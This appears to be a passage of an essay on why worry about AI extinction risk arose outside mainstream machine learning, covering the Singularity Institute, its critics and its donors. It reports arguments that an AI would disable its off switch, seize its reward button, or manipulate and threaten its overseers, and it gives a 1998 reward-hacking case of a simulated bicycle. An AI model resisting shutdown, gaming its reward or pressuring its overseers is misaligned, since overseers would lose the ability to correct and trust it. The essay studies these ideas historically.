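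Like Alexander's list, their statements don't show how many of their colleagues agree. In 2023, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on deep learning, put the risk of an AI catastrophe below 1%.

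## Competing explanations of why the concern grew outside machine learning

Yudkowsky had been giving a similar warning for about twenty years when Hinton and Bengio said in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Scholars, critics and participants disagree about why people outside machine learning raised the concern first. Five of their explanations lead to different expectations about who would raise it and when researchers would listen.

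| Explanation | Who would raise the concern | When researchers would listen |
|---|---|---|
| Talk of human-level AI harmed careers | People with no career in AI to lose, or too eminent to be harmed | When human-level AI became respectable |
| The concern came from transhumanism | Transhumanists, whatever their technical knowledge | When transhumanist ideas reached the people who build and fund AI |
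| The Singularity Institute kept itself apart | Outsiders who wrote for one another | When somebody put the argument in academic form |
| There was nothing to experiment on | People used to reasoning without data, such as philosophers | When real systems misbehaved in measurable ways |
| A few donors paid for the work | Whoever those donors liked | When larger donors paid established researchers too |

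### Ridicule and measurable results

Goertzel gave up the book title "Real AI" because it seemed too controversial. He also felt that research on machines with "real" intelligence lacked the prominence it deserved, according to the South African weekly Vrye Weekblad (2024). Success didn't help such research for long. For decades people had assumed that a computer able to beat the best chess players would have human-like intelligence, but they dropped that assumption as soon as Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

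People who talked about the danger met ridicule too. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell (2010), wrote on its blog in June 2010 that he thought AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame many people laughed off the discussion. None of this testimony shows that anyone lost a job or a grant for discussing human-level AI, though fear of that might have deterred doctoral students.

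Machine learning's standards of evidence also made the subject unattractive. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that mainstream researchers compare programs on shared tests and reward good average performance. A program that succeeds 99.9% of the time may be excellent by that standard, but anyone worried about a catastrophe needs to know what happens in the other 0.1% of cases.

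Ruling out rare failures also takes far more testing than measuring average performance. If a system passes *n* independent trials without failing, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand therefore takes about three thousand clean trials, while ruling out a rate above one in a billion, the target aircraft designers use for catastrophic failures per flight hour, takes about three billion. A young researcher who needed a publication had good reason to work on average performance instead.

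This explains the silence of junior researchers better than it explains the opinions of senior ones. The members of the 2009 AAAI panel were eminent enough to say what they liked, and most of them still doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. Goertzel had already faced ridicule for working openly on AGI, yet he rejected the forecast of extinction. The field's earlier failures were also a fair reason to think human-level AI was far away, so some of the silence may have been honest doubt.

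### Transhumanist assumptions

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that much of the drive to build AGI comes from a group of related ideological movements. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with their money and careers, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future.

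Gebru and Torres trace these ideas to the twentieth-century eugenics movement through transhumanism, as Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper. The biologist Julian Huxley, for example, popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and was a leading British eugenicist. Gebru and Torres think that racist and ableist attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because engineers can develop safety protocols for those.

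Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Goertzel all drew on the Extropians list. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) also treat the singularitarians as the natural starting point for understanding the belief that AGI is coming. They find three reasons for this belief in Vinge's 1993 paper: technology keeps accelerating, machines will eventually cause an intelligence explosion, and nobody will hold back because whoever builds a superintelligence first has so much to gain. People who accept all this will naturally think about superintelligence sooner than people who don't, even if they know little about programming.

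But people who held the same beliefs reached opposite conclusions about danger. Kurzweil shared them and expected people to keep control. Yudkowsky held them both before and after he changed his mind about whether a very intelligent machine would find good goals by itself. Transhumanists had no common doctrine on that question. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply in the magazine *Asterisk*, Brennan questions whether the label is at all informative.

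The ideological account works better for the ambition to build AGI. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, presents the paper as explaining that ambition. The account also helps to explain why the people building AGI and the people worried about it were on the same mailing lists. It explains the fear less well, because the fear is older than the movement. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites Wiener, who was not a transhumanist, warning in 1960 about machines coming to dominate people.

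Even the idea of runaway progress has older sources. Fisher and Severini write that the American historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, based on how quickly coal production doubled. He later predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. But the history of an argument doesn't settle whether it is sound. Omohundro's argument that a chess robot would have a reason to disable its off switch, for example, doesn't depend on who first thought of it.

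### The Institute and its critics

Karnofsky interviewed the Singularity Institute's staff in February 2011. In his notes, he objected that the people best placed to judge the Institute's arguments mostly ignored or rejected them (Karnofsky, 2011). When he asked what the Institute was doing, the first project the staff listed was Michael Vassar's plan for a panel of recognised experts to make sense of research on subjects such as nutrition.

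In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, published in May, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute to donors. He complained that it published little for its size, and that its core staff spent more time on LessWrong posts and "rationality training" than on theory or on the people likely to build AGI. Its supporters seemed to him to think that people who rejected their arguments did so because they were less rational. Karnofsky had read nearly all of Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and enjoyed them, but thought that writing them did not prove Yudkowsky was rational, just as writing good essays about basketball does not prove that someone can play. The theft of $118,803 in 2009, 22% of the Institute's budget that year, also bothered him.

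He wanted the Institute to test itself against the outside world. In 2011 he had suggested to Jaan Tallinn that people with unique insights into AGI should be able to produce something useful along the way, such as better translation software. Tallinn answered that this was like requiring a cure for a terminal disease to have another use.

Karnofsky's main theoretical objection was that the Institute assumed advanced AI must be an agent, and he had found no clear argument from it for that assumption. In his terms, after a planning program works out which action scores highest, an "agent" carries out the action, while a "tool" only displays it, as Google Maps shows a route without driving the car. He expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, because practically all software could. A Friendly agent seemed far more dangerous to him than a tool. Even if 100 of the world's best-qualified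 people had checked the argument for its safety, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because nobody would have tested the theory before relying on it.

Tallinn had already given one answer in an email that he and Karnofsky published with their 2011 conversation. In his example, somebody connects a very simple program to a powerful tool. The program repeatedly queries the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and sends whatever the tool returns. Together they could kill everyone, even though neither part is much of an agent.

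In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator wrote that once one of his programs answered a question reliably, he routinely let it act with as little human input as possible. Karnofsky was right that the Institute had not argued properly for its assumption that AI would act as an agent rather than a tool, but companies have since turned language models into agents in much the same way.

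Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's director, broadly accepted the criticism, saying that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially about past management, or wrong but not yet answered clearly in writing. When he took over and phoned the Institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky admitted that he had known he couldn't run the organisation, and that others he had hoped would run it had also failed. One reader wondered whether people who had overlooked basic books on running a charity might also be overlooking the basics when they disagreed with mainstream AI researchers.

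The Institute's reliance on private conversation caused trouble with AGI researchers too. Yudkowsky wrote in his reply to Karnofsky that, after talking to people at the Institute, Hutter had come to realise that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button. Hutter denied saying so and called these "mainly open questions". Yudkowsky answered that Hutter tended to talk himself out of conclusions, but conceded that his own memory might be wrong. In his book on AIXI, Hutter warns that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, but also suggests that AIXI would probably resist tampering with its own reward. A published exchange would have let other researchers judge the arguments.

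By October 2013 the Institute was trying to reach technical people. It was running workshops and looking for mathematicians and others who might attend, according to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Yudkowsky's next task was to write up unsolved questions about Friendly AI, "maybe on Facebook for the first draft".

One advantage of staying outside universities was that nobody at the Institute had to persuade journal referees that superintelligence was a proper subject. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that people worried about extinction escaped academia's drawbacks by building their own intellectual world, but may have lost some of academia's strengths.

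But the Institute's habits can't explain why so few others took up the concern. Bostrom published a short academic paper on it in 2003, and Omohundro presented his argument at a conference held in cooperation with the AAAI. Mainstream researchers mostly ignored both. Bostrom's 2014 book made similar arguments and received far more attention, and by then deep learning had started to work. Some AI developers had listened to the Institute despite its manner. Tallinn recalled that Moshe Looks, who led AGI development at Google, told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it’s annoying to admit that he’s right".

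### Nothing to experiment on

Karnofsky told Tallinn that the Institute's work seemed like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. By the time anyone could build an AGI, he expected researchers to have much better tools for understanding intelligence, which might make the earlier theory useless. If there was nothing to test in 2003, an experimental scientist had little to contribute, but a philosopher could still ask what followed from a few assumptions.

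The timing supports this, because the subject spread quickly through ordinary conferences after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described failures that people could study in existing systems. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025, including the largest in machine learning. They counted 2,874 papers on safety alone and another 609 that combined it with ethics.

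Yet researchers already had small examples of machines exploiting badly chosen rewards. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They had rewarded it for moving towards the goal but not penalised it for moving away, so it rode in circles near the start and kept collecting the reward. An AI safety researcher would now call this reward hacking, but at the time it was a mistake to correct before continuing. Besides examples, researchers therefore needed a reason to think that such mistakes would become dangerous, and rapid progress later gave them one.

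Some critics think the subject still lacks evidence. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold but unsupported claims, including speculative calculations of when a catastrophe might begin. Few papers considered who owns the computers or how politics might affect the outcome. But the reviewers searched for phrases such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", and kept only papers mainly about that risk. They would have excluded a technical study of reward hacking that never mentioned extinction, so the sample leaves out much of the experimental work.

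The experiments also have problems. Navaie checked ten papers on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals and behaviour fit human values, and found that none cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. The sample is small and only one person read the papers, but even a generous estimate from them suggests that fewer than three in ten alignment papers have such a check.

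### Thiel, Tallinn and the other donors

The Institute cost little to run, and a few donors could keep it going. In its early years it paid Yudkowsky through research grants. According to its tax filings, it received $125,000 from Peter Thiel in 2007, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell, for a total of $323,000. Thiel's foundation gave more than $1,627,000 in all, according to Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a profile on a life-extension website. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists both the foundation and Tallinn among donors of at least $500,000, but doesn't give exact sums.

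A grant committee would probably have asked for a degree, a publication record and a plan with measurable results, and Yudkowsky had none of these in 2001. But donors could choose to support him on their own judgment. Yudkowsky's account supports this explanation, since he said that the Institute survived its poor management only because it kept receiving money until it found Muehlhauser.

It is less certain that public funders would have refused. In October 2013, thirteen years after its founding, the Institute was still testing whether grant writing worked. The donors also didn't create the concern, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom were arguing about extinction in 1999, before the Institute existed.

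Not every donor shared the Institute's views. Karnofsky, who had heard Thiel speak at the Singularity Summits, thought Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, which fits badly with believing that AGI will be catastrophic by default. Thiel's fund put about $2.25 million into DeepMind, more than the reported total of his foundation's gifts to the Institute. His money helped both the Institute and an AGI developer, so it explains the Institute's survival better than it explains why people feared AGI.

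Larger donations came later. Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and which Karnofsky, a former critic, helped to lead, had given the Institute over $14.7 million by July 2022, about nine times the total reported for Thiel's foundation. Musk's $10 million for AI safety research in 2015 also reached established academics. Researchers took up the subject as more money became available, but AI was advancing rapidly in the same years, so it is hard to separate the two effects.

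### A community or a belief system

Sociological studies explain the concern's spread better than its origin. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues describe people worried about AI as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. The community sustains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers from the community's forums. On this account, newcomers would come mostly through friends and reading groups, and the concern would gain influence as members took jobs in companies, universities and government.

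Funding sped up this growth. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, committed large sums to the community. The fund closed when FTX went bankrupt that year, but the community continued to grow.

Safety researchers aren't unusually closed as a group, though a close-knit group can repeat its own mistakes. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations in their sample stayed within either safety or ethics, the study of present harms such as biased decisions. Safety researchers worked within their own group 73.5% of the time, and ethics researchers did so 68.2% of the time. By then many safety researchers were publishing at the main machine learning conferences, so the sharpest division was no longer between them and the mainstream.

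Some journalists treat AGI as something like a faith. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, part of an MIT Technology Review series on conspiracy theories, Heaven (2025) calls a machine that can do everything "a dream, unmoored from reality". HOLO quotes Jeremy Cohen, an anthropologist of religion whom Heaven consulted, as finding "magical thinking" in the popular idea of AGI.

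*Intelligence artificielle générale* (Guillaud, 2025), a French account of Heaven's article, lists the features that Heaven thinks AGI shares with conspiracy theories: a story flexible enough to survive failed predictions, the promise of a better future for those who discover hidden truths, and the offer of rescue from the horrors of the world.

The point about failed predictions is fair for some forecasts. In 2002, Goertzel expected to finish his system within five years, and he kept working towards AGI when he didn't. But other forecasts, such as Legg's median date of 2028, can fail in a way everyone would notice. The claim that AGI is unmoored from reality also looked weaker within a year, after GPT-6 Astra's results in research-level mathematics.

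Other writers suspect that AI companies spread the concern. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* calls extinction a story that the AI industry itself has imposed. O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) criticises technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. Companies may well benefit from this story now, but they can't have started it, because there was no AGI industry when Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued about extinction in 2003.

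Fisher and Severini question how much technical expertise matters, arguing that people disagree about AI's future mainly because they have different views of history and technological change. They cite Hinton, who attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to mood and said that his own worry came from being "mildly depressed". If Fisher and Severini are right, knowing how to train a neural network was never much help in judging the danger, and it is less surprising that outsiders raised it first. But technical results did change researchers' expectations. According to Selman, after machines began to see and hear, many researchers came to think that AI was accelerating.
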